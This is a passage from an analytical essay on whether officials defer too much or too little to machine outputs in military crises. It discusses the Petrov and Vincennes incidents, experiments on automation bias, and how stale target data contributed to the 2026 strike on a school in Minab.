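The alarm was false. Forden and colleagues think that high clouds above a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors, where it looked like a rocket's exhaust. The sun, the base and the satellite happened to be in line. The number of reported launches rose from one to five as different clouds caught the light, so the later alerts added almost no evidence to the first. A view from another angle could have exposed the error, but more readings from the same satellite wouldn't have. The next year the Soviet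 Union apparently assigned a satellite in a different orbit to provide that view.

In Elga's terms, Petrov had information that the program lacked, including a belief about how an American attack would begin. He also knew that the system had flaws, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. Even a reliable warning system can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a real attack on a given night was one in 100,000, and that the system would catch any attack but also gave a false alarm one night in 1,000. Only about one alarm in a hundred would be real, so an operator could respect the system and still doubt its warning.

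Petrov's judgment was less secure than its fame suggests. Radar operators saw nothing, but the satellites were meant to detect launches before radar could, so the lack of radar confirmation meant little in the first few minutes. A small opening strike on Soviet command posts might also have looked like five missiles. Petrov put the odds at 50/50, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015). The same article quotes Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general and expert on Russia's nuclear forces, who said that Soviet leaders would have waited for radar confirmation before retaliating. Petrov was right to report his doubts, but he probably wasn't the only safeguard against a nuclear war.

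### What the Vincennes crew could see

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that both civilian and military aircraft used. Seven minutes later the cruiser shot the airliner down, killing about 290 people. The ship had Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar, displays them to the crew and guides missiles.

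According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the ship's data tapes show an aircraft climbing steadily from take-off and transmitting code 6760 in Mode III, the identification mode civilian aircraft use. The crew believed they were facing a diving F-14 fighter.

The crew's displays showed different information. An operator who selected the aircraft at a console could read its altitude, speed and code. The large screens in front of the captain showed its position, course and speed, but couldn't show its altitude in real time. An operator at a separate panel, which displayed replies from aircraft transponders, briefly saw code 1100 in Mode II, a military mode. The ship's intelligence linked that code to Iranian F-14s. But Aegis never attached the reply to the airliner's track, and it could have come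 from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had left the panel set to the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on.

One crew member had already labelled the track "unknown-assumed enemy". Another then tagged it as an F-14 on the large computer display, so anyone who read that tag was reading a colleague's opinion.

In their West Point study, Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. They use the case to illustrate the harm from *algorithm aversion*, which means rejecting an algorithm's advice even though it is better than the alternative. The inquiry supports only the narrower claim that Aegis recorded a civilian code and a climb. The system couldn't identify types of aircraft, and the code didn't prove that this one was civilian, since military aircraft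 can also transmit in Mode III and Iranian ones had sometimes followed civilian air routes.

The crew's harmful deference was mostly to colleagues, whose reports they accepted without weighing the altitude data. One petty officer kept reporting that the aircraft was descending, although the read-out at his own console would have shown it climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed these reports on without checking them, and later told investigators that the data didn't "mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. The captain was busy with the gunboats and relied on this officer in turn.

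The crew had other chances to catch the mistake. One officer stood up and said that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand in acknowledgement. A sailor looked for the flight in the published schedule but missed it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark room, a change of time zone and the flight's late departure.

The inquiry concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had used the system's information alone. Its reviewers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the false report of a descent had determined the captain's decision, because the aircraft was still approaching, hadn't answered warnings and could have attacked from its true altitude. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought that the last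 report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal.

Always following the machine would have failed in 1983, as trusting the people did in 1988. Even on the Vincennes, advice to follow the machine would have needed to specify which display, because the error began when an operator believed a real reading but matched it to the wrong aircraft.

The altitude reading on the Vincennes deserved more weight than Petrov's alarm, for reasons knowable at the time. The ship's radar measured the airliner's height, the airliner's transponder reported it separately, and both showed a climb. Petrov's five alerts came from one satellite, and "launch" was a computer's interpretation of bright spots. The officer on the Vincennes could also have checked the reported descent by glancing at the console in front of him, while Petrov had no such check in the few minutes he had to decide.

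## Experiments on whether officials defer

An experimenter can give two groups of people the same advice and tell only one group that it came from a machine, a comparison that the records of a real crisis can't provide. To show that people relied on the machine more than they should have, the experimenter also has to know how good the advice was. Few experiments meet both conditions, and fewer still involve people who might one day handle a crisis.

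In early experiments in simulated cockpits in the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka gave people an automated aid that was usually right, along with ordinary instruments for checking it. People missed problems that the aid did not announce, and they sometimes followed its wrong instructions even though the instruments contradicted them. Mosier and Skitka called this a "heuristic replacement" for vigilance, meaning that people used the aid as a shortcut. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI's risks, cites evidence of similar errors among people who use newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis. How common the errors are seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result.

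The cockpit results apply only partly to officials. A pilot can check a warning against a gauge in seconds, but an official who reads that forty trucks mean an attack has no similarly quick way to check that claim.

### Telling friend from enemy

Horowitz and Kahn used a military task and a far larger sample, 9,000 adults in nine countries that included the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail, and practised on five pictures with feedback. Then they had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten more pictures, in which parts of the plane were hidden. After most answers, a supposed team-mate offered an opinion, and the participant could keep or change the answer.

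The team-mate was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Participants read that it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still in training. The experimenters made the team-mate's opinion right or wrong at random, and in one of the nine conditions the team-mate gave no opinion.

People switched on 23 percent of the trials in which they could, and they didn't consistently favour the machine. When the team-mate had supposedly had extensive training, they switched most often for the human. When the team-mate was still in training, they switched more often for the AI. In one of the paper's regressions, the AI label raises switching by 4.5 percentage points, but that regression covers all 90,160 trials, including some 10,000 in which no advice arrived and nobody could switch. Counting those trials as refusals would by itself lower the average switching rate in non-AI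 trials by about 4.6 points, enough to produce the whole effect.

Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's knowledge of AI from 0 to 1, based on quiz answers, general familiarity with AI, and experience such as programming. Their main result is that the estimated chance of switching after an algorithm's advice rose from 20 percent at the bottom of the scale to 25 percent in the middle, then fell to 16 percent at the top. They explain this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of beginners to overrate their own understanding. On this account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little think they understand it, and people who know a lot have learned where it fails.

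The evidence for the rise is stronger than the evidence for the size of the fall. Nobody in the sample scored above 0.86, and at that score the paper's coefficients give a 19 or 20 percent chance of switching. The 16 percent figure is for a perfect score, which no one achieved. Only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly. The curve also combines switches that corrected a mistake with switches that introduced one. The results for participants who had done badly during practice are better evidence of discernment. Among them, the share of switches that were corrections grew with knowledge of AI, from about half to nearly 70 percent.

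Calling any of this automation bias is difficult for another reason. The algorithm was right half the time, no better than chance, so its advice deserved no weight. But participants had no way to find that out, and they had got only 53 percent of the practice pictures right themselves. People who are nearly guessing have good reason to consider advice from a system that has supposedly passed extensive tests. Horowitz and Kahn measured how people treat advice of unknown quality, which is what many officials get from new software. Their experiment doesn't show whether people would keep following advice they had reason to doubt.

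People's opinion of their own skill also mattered. Those who got every practice picture right switched after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right. The perfect scorers switched about 20 percent of the time when the algorithm was described as well tested and 16 percent of the time for the other algorithm. After advice from the well-trained human analyst, people switched about 24 percent of the time regardless of their practice scores. The participants who were best at the task therefore deferred more to a trained human than to a trained machine, which is the opposite of what the premise predicts. The description of the algorithm made less difference to people who already had little trust in AI.

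### The West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues later gave the same test to their West Point cadets. They invited all 529 students on a compulsory international relations course, offering a tiny bonus on the course grade, and 236 completed the survey. They compared the cadets with the 702 people aged 25 or younger from the nine-country survey. They counted errors only on the five easier pictures, where the visible parts of the plane were enough to identify it.

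The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. By the paper's count, the cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent.

All four percentages have the same kind of denominator, which is every easier picture that came with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. There were 516 such trials for the cadets and 1,592 for the public. In about half of them the advice was correct, so nobody could have made the error of following wrong advice. Leaving those trials out roughly doubles the rates:

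cadets: 20 / 258 ≈ 8 percent  
public: 143 / 796 ≈ 18 percent

Kahn and colleagues ran a regression on the wrong-advice trials alone, adjusting for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and knowledge of AI. The adjusted rates were 8.3 percent for the cadets (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 percent for the public (15.0 to 21.3). These are almost exactly the raw rates, so none of those traits accounts for the gap between the two groups.

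The results cast doubt on the idea that the cadets did better because they knew more about AI. Their knowledge scores were nearly twice the public's, but in the regression a person's AI background didn't predict the error. The regression fits a straight line, though, so it would miss a rise followed by a fall like the one in the earlier study. Something about West Point, or about the people who go there, seems to have made a difference, but the experiment can't identify it.

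The figures for rejected advice are harder to interpret. If the advice was correct in about half the trials, and people rejected correct advice in 45 percent of all trials, then they rejected it about 90 percent of the time. It isn't credible that people turned down nine good corrections out of ten. The study counted keeping an answer as rejecting the advice, and the cadets had got 77 percent of the practice pictures right. In most of these trials they must already have given the correct answer, and the algorithm agreed with them. So the count mixes agreement with refusal. Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, though they grant that people may keep an answer out of confidence in themselves rather than distrust of the machine. The numbers don't support even the weaker conclusion that people refused good corrections more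 often than they accepted bad ones.

The comparison between machine and human advisers is more useful for testing the premise. Calling the adviser an AI raised switching rates very little. Cadets switched in 6.5 percent of trials with AI advice and 6.1 percent with human advice, while the public switched in 12.1 and 11.1 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant. The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high, at 14 percent for the cadets and 23 percent for the public, so the differences between advisers are more reliable than the rates themselves.

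Describing the adviser as well tested had a larger effect. Cadets switched in 8.5 percent of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it wasn't. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of good calibration, and outside the experiment it probably would be. But in the experiment the "tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other one, so the cadets were acting on an assurance alone. An official who has read a contractor's claims about a new warning system is in much the same position.

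The cadets' situation only partly resembled that of officials in a crisis. They had to identify an aircraft under time pressure, a task at which the crew of the Vincennes failed, and they will soon be junior officers. But they were filling in a survey that took a median of 12 minutes, and a mistake had no consequences for them. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026).

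### How far people move towards advice

Much of what officials get from software is a number, and a number allows partial deference. Psychologists measure this with the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an analyst counts 25 trucks, sees that the program counted 40, and revises her count to 31. She has moved her count by 6 out of a possible 15, so she gave the program's count a weight of 0.4. A weight of 0 would mean ignoring the program, and 1 would mean copying it. This is the same quantity as w in the earlier calculation of how much weight a machine deserves.

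Whether a weight of 0.4 is too high or too low depends on how accurate the program is. In the earlier example, the analyst's counts scattered by 4 trucks and the machine's by 1. If the machine has no bias, 0.4 is far too low and gives her a squared error of 5.9, when the best possible is just under 1. If the machine has a bias of six trucks, 0.4 is close to ideal, with a squared error of 11.7 against a best possible 11.2.

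Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used this measure to isolate the effect of the label. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then showed them all the same advice, 163 pounds. Half read that it was the average guess of earlier participants, and half that an algorithm had calculated it from such guesses. Both descriptions were true. Participants gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when it was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to people.

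Only the label on the advice differed, so this is deference in the strict sense, but it wasn't excessive. When an adviser is as accurate as the person being advised, the best weight to give the advice is generally about one half, and this advice was only one pound off. Most people give other people's advice too little weight, typically 30 to 35 percent, so the machine label moved them toward the best weight. The same shift would do harm if the advice were bad, but Logg and colleagues deliberately gave people good advice and didn't test that.

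They then repeated the exercise with 70 national security professionals, mostly US government employees and contractors with an average age of 46, and 301 members of the public. Everyone estimated the weight and made three forecasts. The first was whether Britain would formally start leaving the European Union by July 2017, and the second was whether a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage before the end of 2016. The third was about sales of electric cars.

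The public again gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from people. The professionals gave little weight to either, less than the 30 percent usual in such research. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's.

Of the participants in these experiments, these professionals are the closest to the analysts who would read a machine's report in a crisis, and they showed no sign of deferring to the algorithm. They discounted human advice as well, so they were not averse to algorithms in particular. They also had little reason to trust the algorithm. For the forecasts, the human advice was an average from a tournament with thousands of forecasters, while the other group read only that the estimate came from "an algorithm". Ignoring the advice was not always a mistake, since it gave the cyber sanctions a 12 percent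 chance and they happened. The forecasts date from 2016, long before chatbots, so today's professionals may be more receptive.

The standard evidence for algorithm aversion comes from experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published in 2015. People who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to bet on it, even when it was more accurate than the human alternative. Participants who hadn't seen the mistakes either preferred the algorithm or had no preference. Logg and colleagues point out that the experiments therefore don't prove a general distrust of algorithms, though later writers often cite them as if they did.

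People's willingness to rely on an algorithm depends partly on whose judgment it would replace. When Logg and colleagues let people choose whose estimate would determine their bonus, 88 percent chose an algorithm over another participant, but only 66 percent chose it over themselves. Some of what looks like distrust of machines is therefore confidence in one's own judgment, which senior officials tend to have. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people asked to choose between a human and an algorithm in various settings split about equally. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others kept their original preference.

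### Advice that suits what people already think

The average weight people give an algorithm's advice can hide *selective adherence*, a pattern that matters more in a crisis. It means following the advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believed. Public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for it in a series of experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of how teachers would perform and other evidence that contradicted it. Some read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others read that a human expert had.

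The participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert again made no significant difference.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc later repeated the design with 1,345 Dutch civil servants. They again found no automation bias, and this time no selective adherence either. They suspect the timing explains this, because a national scandal had just broken over the authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits. If so, officials can learn to be careful about a particular kind of bias after a public disaster. A foreign ministry may not have had an equivalent lesson about bias in its own view of an adversary.

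If officials did treat reports about an adversary in this way, they could turn balanced advice into a slanted picture. Take an official who expects the worst of a rival government. Suppose that half the machine's reports put the chance of an attack 20 points above the official's own estimate and half put it 20 points below. Suppose too that the official gives alarming reports a weight of 0.5 and reassuring ones a weight of 0.1. The average shift per report is

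½ × (0.5 × 20) − ½ × (0.1 × 20) = +4 points

In this example, the machine is unbiased and the official gives its reports an average weight of only 0.3, yet each report raises the estimate by four points on average. A researcher who looked only at the average weight would conclude that the official resists machines. The weights are invented, and none of these experiments applied the idea to threat assessment. But perceived objectivity could make the habit of favoring agreeable reports worse, because an official who has accepted only those reports can still tell colleagues that a neutral machine produced them.

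In an experiment, Zhong and Xu asked 322 Chinese emergency officials about adopting an AI system's recommendations. They varied whether the system reasoned the way officials do and whether it expressed empathy. Matching reasoning had a strong effect on adoption, and empathy had a weaker one. Zhong and Xu's explanation is that familiar reasoning gives officials a rationale they can defend if things go wrong, which lowers their risk of blame.

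This fits Porter's account of officials who turn to impersonal methods for protection against critics. The worry is that a recommendation can follow the approved reasoning and still be wrong because it rests on an old map, and the official who adopts it will be able to defend the mistake. However, the experiment had no group that received the same advice from a human, so it can't show that officials gave the advice more weight because it came from a machine. Floods and storms also differ from adversaries, so findings about one kind of crisis may not apply to the other.

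### Security professionals in a simulated crisis

Christopher Whyte, a security scholar at Virginia Commonwealth University, has come closest to testing officials in a real crisis. For his article "Bolts from the blue", he ran two large simulations of an unfolding crisis with military and policy professionals. The university's Wilder School, where he teaches, describes three versions of the crisis: one without AI, one with AI as a decision-support tool, and one in which AI had the authority to act alone. Participants hesitated, reported more uncertainty and asked for more intelligence when AI was in charge. When it was a tactical aid, they behaved much as people do in a crisis without AI.

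The hesitation appeared when the machine could act by itself, so it isn't evidence that security professionals are wary of machine advice. When the machine only supported decisions, Whyte's result was closer to "no visible change". That is evidence against the claim that the mere presence of AI makes officials passive. It is weaker evidence against subtler forms of deference, because officials' behaviour can look normal from outside even when they base it on a bad report.

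A minority behaved quite differently from the average. *Artificial Intelligence and the "Great Machine" Problem* (Whyte, 2025) found that professionals who saw AI as a full replacement for their own work did not show the same restraint. They accepted risks and pressed ahead, and education did less to make them prudent. The study involved almost 700 American and European professionals, according to the VCU Wilder School, and only a small group held this view.

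A crisis depends on perhaps a dozen people, and a population average may not describe them. Even a small group can therefore matter if one of its members holds a key post. Still, Whyte observed the belief in this group and didn't assign it at random, so another trait, such as a taste for risk, may explain both the belief and the rashness.

An earlier pair of experiments on cyber conflict suggests that perceived human involvement may influence decision-makers more than the machine does. *Learning to trust Skynet* (Whyte, 2023) reports that technical expertise helped decision-makers judge how useful and credible an input was. But when they thought a person had helped produce the input, expertise helped less, and they became willing to act on less information.

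A minister who hears about the forty trucks from a briefer may therefore assume that somebody has checked the report, and relax for that reason rather than out of faith in machines. An experiment that compares "AI" with "human" labels will miss this, because the minister's report is labelled as human but contains a machine's error.

### What the subjects never faced

The experiments give only weak support to the claim that officials defer to machines in particular. When experimenters labeled the same advice as coming from a machine or a person, the machine label made the general public rely on it more in some tasks, made no clear difference among cadets, and didn't make national security professionals rely on it more. People do follow wrong advice, but for reasons that also apply to human advisers, such as doubt about their own skill or an assurance that the source is well tested. The opposite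 claim, that officials usually disregard good machine advice, has some support from the professionals in Logg and colleagues' experiment and very little from the cadets.

The people in these experiments answered alone, whereas crisis decisions come from groups. Whether a group catches more errors depends on whether its members judge a report independently or trust one another. If three officers each judged a wrong report independently and accepted it at the cadets' rate of 8.3 percent, all three would accept it about once in 1,700 times. If the second and third officers simply trusted the first, all three would accept it about once in 12. The petty officer's mistaken reports on the Vincennes spread through this kind of trust. Kahn and colleagues propose experiments with teams, partly to study what happens when trusting a system is part of an organisation's procedures.

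The experiments also leave open how seniority affects deference. Horowitz and Kahn defend using the general public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that nothing about the task should make elites better at it. This argument is reasonable for identifying aircraft, but it doesn't extend to a head of government judging a rival's intentions. Kahn and colleagues say that even within the armed forces, sergeants, officers in other services and mid-career officers may be more or less prone to these errors than cadets.

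Participants stood to gain course credit, small bonuses or a ticket in a raffle for an iPad. Real responsibility might make people check more carefully, or stick to whatever they could defend at an inquiry. There are hints of both in the experiments with Chinese officials and Dutch civil servants.

The largest gap between these experiments and real crisis decisions is the kind of error involved. A careful person could see that the algorithm was wrong on the easier aircraft pictures, but no one could on the harder ones, where a key feature was completely hidden. Kahn and colleagues sensibly left those harder trials out of their error count, but an official reading a report built on an outdated map faces the same kind of hidden error. The experimenters also made the advice wrong at random, while a fault in the data would make it wrong in the same direction every time, so each report would seem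 to confirm the last.

These advisers also had no time to build a reputation. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made more automation errors with aids that had been consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. A warning system that has been right every day for a year, because nothing has happened, may get far more trust than an unknown algorithm in a twelve-minute survey. The rates of 8 and 18 percent could well be too low, then, for the case that matters, when a familiar system fails for the first time with no visible sign on the screen.

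## Biased and incomplete data, and why the output does not show them

A system can work exactly as designed and still give a wrong answer because its data is bad. This can happen without AI. During the Kosovo war in 1999, the CIA used outdated maps to locate the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency and mistakenly picked the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The resulting airstrike killed three Chinese citizens. Better bombs or more careful pilots would not have prevented this, because the target itself was wrong. According to the New York Times (2026), military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

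### Stale and missing records

Stale records in a target database, meaning those that were once true but no longer are, probably err mostly by listing former military sites as current ones. Analysts who are looking for soldiers have a reason to notice when soldiers move into a building. They have less reason to notice when the soldiers leave and a clinic opens there, so the old entry stays, and such entries accumulate over the years. Some American target data for Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an investigation by the Los Angeles Times.

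Other facts never enter the data, often for reasons connected with the question. The political scientist Nils Weidmann studied one such reason in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (2016). Researchers often count attacks in civil wars from news reports, and some had found more violence in places with mobile phone coverage. Weidmann compared news-based data on Afghanistan with the US military's own log of incidents, which didn't depend on a journalist hearing about an attack. Attacks in places with phone coverage were more likely to reach the news. Part of the apparent link between phones and violence could therefore come from phones helping journalists to learn about violence. (The military log has gaps too, since soldiers mostly record what happens near them.)

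Suppose two districts each have 100 attacks a year, but journalists hear about 60 percent of the attacks in the district with phone coverage and 30 percent in the other. A forecasting program that uses their reports would have 60 attacks for the first district and 30 for the second, so its output would show the first as twice as violent. After ten years, the counts would be 600 and 300. The ratio would be just as wrong, but with ten times as many cases, the difference would be more statistically significant in a standard test.

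If a company then puts up a phone mast in the second district, the count there doubles although the fighting hasn't changed. A program that looks for sudden rises in violence would report an escalation.

### An adversary who hides things

India tested nuclear weapons at Pokhran in May 1998, surprising the US government. Indian engineers had a good idea of when American satellites passed overhead and did much of the work at night or between passes, so the preparations for the test caused the gaps in the satellite imagery.

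Concealment changes what a quiet picture means. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 percent chance that a state is preparing a test. In past cases, preparations showed up in satellite pictures 90 percent of the time, and the pictures were always quiet when there were no preparations. If the pictures are quiet now, the probability of a test is

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 2 percent

But suppose this state hides its work so well that preparations show up only 10 percent of the time. The same quiet pictures now give

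(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 18 percent

A program that learned from the past cases will output 2 percent either way. No one can tell from the pictures which calculation is right, because the two states look identical from above.

Analysts can also overcorrect. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American analysts often explained the lack of evidence for banned weapons as a sign that Iraq was hiding them. No image can reassure an analyst who reasons this way, because even images that show no activity are treated as proof of concealment.

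Adversaries can also fool a program by looking unlike its training data. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a test in which eight US Marines tried to approach a camera system trained to detect people. Two somersaulted towards it, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed up as a fir tree. The system detected none of them, though a human sentry would probably have been suspicious of the box.

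Ordinary camouflage can also hide targets from automatic targeting. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian interviewed by Air Force Times, estimated that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because of camouflage. The same article gives Pentagon figures for Maven that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. The software may have improved in the more than two years since then. But anyone who relied on the overall figure of 60 percent would have expected at least twice the accuracy Maven had in bad weather, and an adversary can choose to move in those conditions.

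### Labels, and the shortage of past crises

If the labels in a model's training data repeat an old misjudgment, the model will learn it. In 2019, for example, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Its designers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's treatment, as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. But the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, so the program could predict cost well and still rate the Black patients as healthier. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those chosen from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

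Testing a model against the same labels can't reveal errors in them. Suppose analysts have labelled 1,000 buildings as military or civilian, and 30 of the labels are wrong. A model that copies every label is right about only 970 buildings but scores 100 percent on the test. A model that is right about all 1,000 scores 97 percent, so a ministry that chooses by score will buy the less accurate model.

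In *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025), SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that bias could lead users of a targeting system to mistake civilians for fighters. That would make it harder for them to meet their duty under the laws of war to tell the two apart. This legal argument doesn't depend on an estimate of how often such mistakes happen.

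For crises between states, even biased examples are scarce. The International Crisis Behavior project, a standard academic dataset, lists roughly 500 international crises since 1918. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig counted only 20 between 1945 and 2001 that involved nuclear-armed states on both sides. None ended in nuclear war, which is reassuring but not very informative. If each had carried a 14 percent chance of nuclear war, all 20 would still have passed without one about 5 percent of the time:

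(1 − 0.14)²⁰ ≈ 0.05

By the usual statistical standard, the record of past crises can't rule out any risk below about 14 percent per crisis. Even this calculation treats the Cuban missile crisis and the Kargil war between India and Pakistan as repetitions of the same experiment. Engineers could train a program on thousands of simulated crises instead, but it would learn the simulation designers' assumptions about how leaders behave.

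### What a confidence score leaves out

If a system labels a building as a barracks with a confidence score of 0.97, it calculates that score as if the record of the building were correct. The chance that the building is a barracks today also depends on whether the record is still true.

Suppose that 1 percent of military sites change their use each year. A record that someone last checked seven years ago is still current with a probability of 0.99⁷, or about 0.93. If the system is right 97 percent of the time on current records and always wrong on stale ones, the chance that its label is right is

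0.97 × 0.93 ≈ 0.90

After 20 years the chance is about 0.79. Unless the score accounts for the record's age, the screen shows 0.97 in both cases.

People often use scores to decide what to check. Take 1,000 target records, of which 20 are stale. The system is right on 97 percent of the other 980, so it makes about 29 ordinary mistakes, such as taking a warehouse for a barracks. Staff have time to review 100 records and sensibly pick the 100 with the lowest scores. If the stale records score like the others, they are spread evenly through the ranking, and the expected number in the review is

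20 × 100 / 1,000 = 2

The other 18 go through. There is also about a 12 percent chance that the review includes no stale records at all.

If the scores are good at picking out ordinary mistakes, the 100 lowest might include 25 of the 29. The reviewers would then correct 27 errors, more than half of the total, so the staff could easily think that this review had gone well. But 18 of the 22 errors left in the list would be stale records.

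Sorting the records by the date of the last check could do much better. If the 20 stale records are all among the 100 oldest, the same amount of work would find them all. To sort this way, the staff need the provenance of each record, which the score doesn't contain.

Stale records can score lower or higher than the others, contrary to the assumption that they score the same. If the system compares each record with a recent satellite image, a building that has changed since it was recorded should match poorly and get a lower score. If the score rises with the number of past reports that agree, a closed barracks that analysts described ten times while it was open may score higher than a new one they have described once.

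Even a correct detection can omit a fact that matters to the decision. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars, a London group that records civilian casualties, describes a 2019 raid by US special forces on the compound of the Islamic State's leader in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the software still detected the vehicle correctly, but no score for "vehicle" would have shown who was in it.

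Language models have a similar but less obvious limitation. In *Tell me what you don't know* (2024), Sarah Logan, a scholar of international relations, argues that these models do not indicate what information they lack, whereas a good intelligence analyst is supposed to. A model writes its answer from its training text and whatever documents it receives. When asked to summarise a file on a naval base, it has no list of the documents missing from the file, and the summary will usually read just as smoothly without them.

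Developers can train a model to express uncertainty, and current models often do so when a question is hard or the documents conflict. This training helps less when the file is consistent but wrong. A model with access to other sources might find the missing fact, so the strength of Logan's argument depends partly on which sources the model can search.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, an American missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The strike shows in unusual detail how an organisation can have correct information and still act as if it were false. However, it was a targeting decision in a war that leaders had already chosen, not a case of leaders misjudging each other in a crisis.

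The school building had once belonged to the neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. The New York Times compared satellite pictures and found that a fence had gone up between the two from 2013 to 2016. Watchtowers near the building had disappeared and three public entrances had opened. The asphalt had a sports field painted on it, and the walls were blue and pink.

An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. According to The Decoder, that tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. In the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, a US official said that word of the discovery had not spread far enough among intelligence and military staffs, and that the people who developed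 the targets didn't know the building was a school.

The target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years late. In 2020, Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the database, had also paid less attention to Iran's navy than to Iran's missiles, China or North Korea. President Trump then made the navy a top target, so the military relied heavily on records that had been a low priority for years.

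When the agency's data reached US Central Command, which was running the war, they still labelled the school as a military target. Officers there used the data to create the coordinates for the strike. Intelligence officers are supposed to check old data against newer satellite imagery, but The Decoder reports that the imagery in this case was seven years old.

If that is right, the imagery dated from about 2019, several years after the fence went up, and should already have shown it. The analyst who wrote the note in 2019 did see that the site had changed. So the label was probably older than the imagery. A screen that displayed only the imagery's date would have made the record look more current than it was.

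American procedure also includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it remains unclear whether anyone ordered vetting. One former senior intelligence official thought it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign.

The strike came on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and the school's staff phoned parents to ask them to pick up their children. One father collected his ten-year-old son and drove to a supermarket, where he heard the explosions ten minutes later. The Associated Press found from satellite imagery that the attack hit at least five buildings in the compound. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two cruise missiles struck the school.

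It was one of more than 1,000 targets that American and Israeli forces hit within 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). That total gives an idea of how many records had to be right on the same day. If only 2 percent of them had been stale, as in the earlier example, about 20 strikes would have hit the wrong kind of place. The total works out to about one target every 86 seconds, but staff had prepared many of the targets in advance, so this rate doesn't show how long anyone spent checking each one.

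Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, of whom 123 were children aged 13 or younger and 34 were adults, mostly school staff. It estimates that 157 to 168 people were killed and another 95 to 111 injured. The UN mission also counted 157 dead. Iranian officials claimed in March that at least 175 people had died, and state media later put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, a total of 182.

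The data on the death toll were also incomplete. Iran shut down the internet on the day of the attack and kept most foreign journalists out, and families were afraid to talk. For months the only detailed account came from the government, which was using the dead in its propaganda.

### The dispute over the cause

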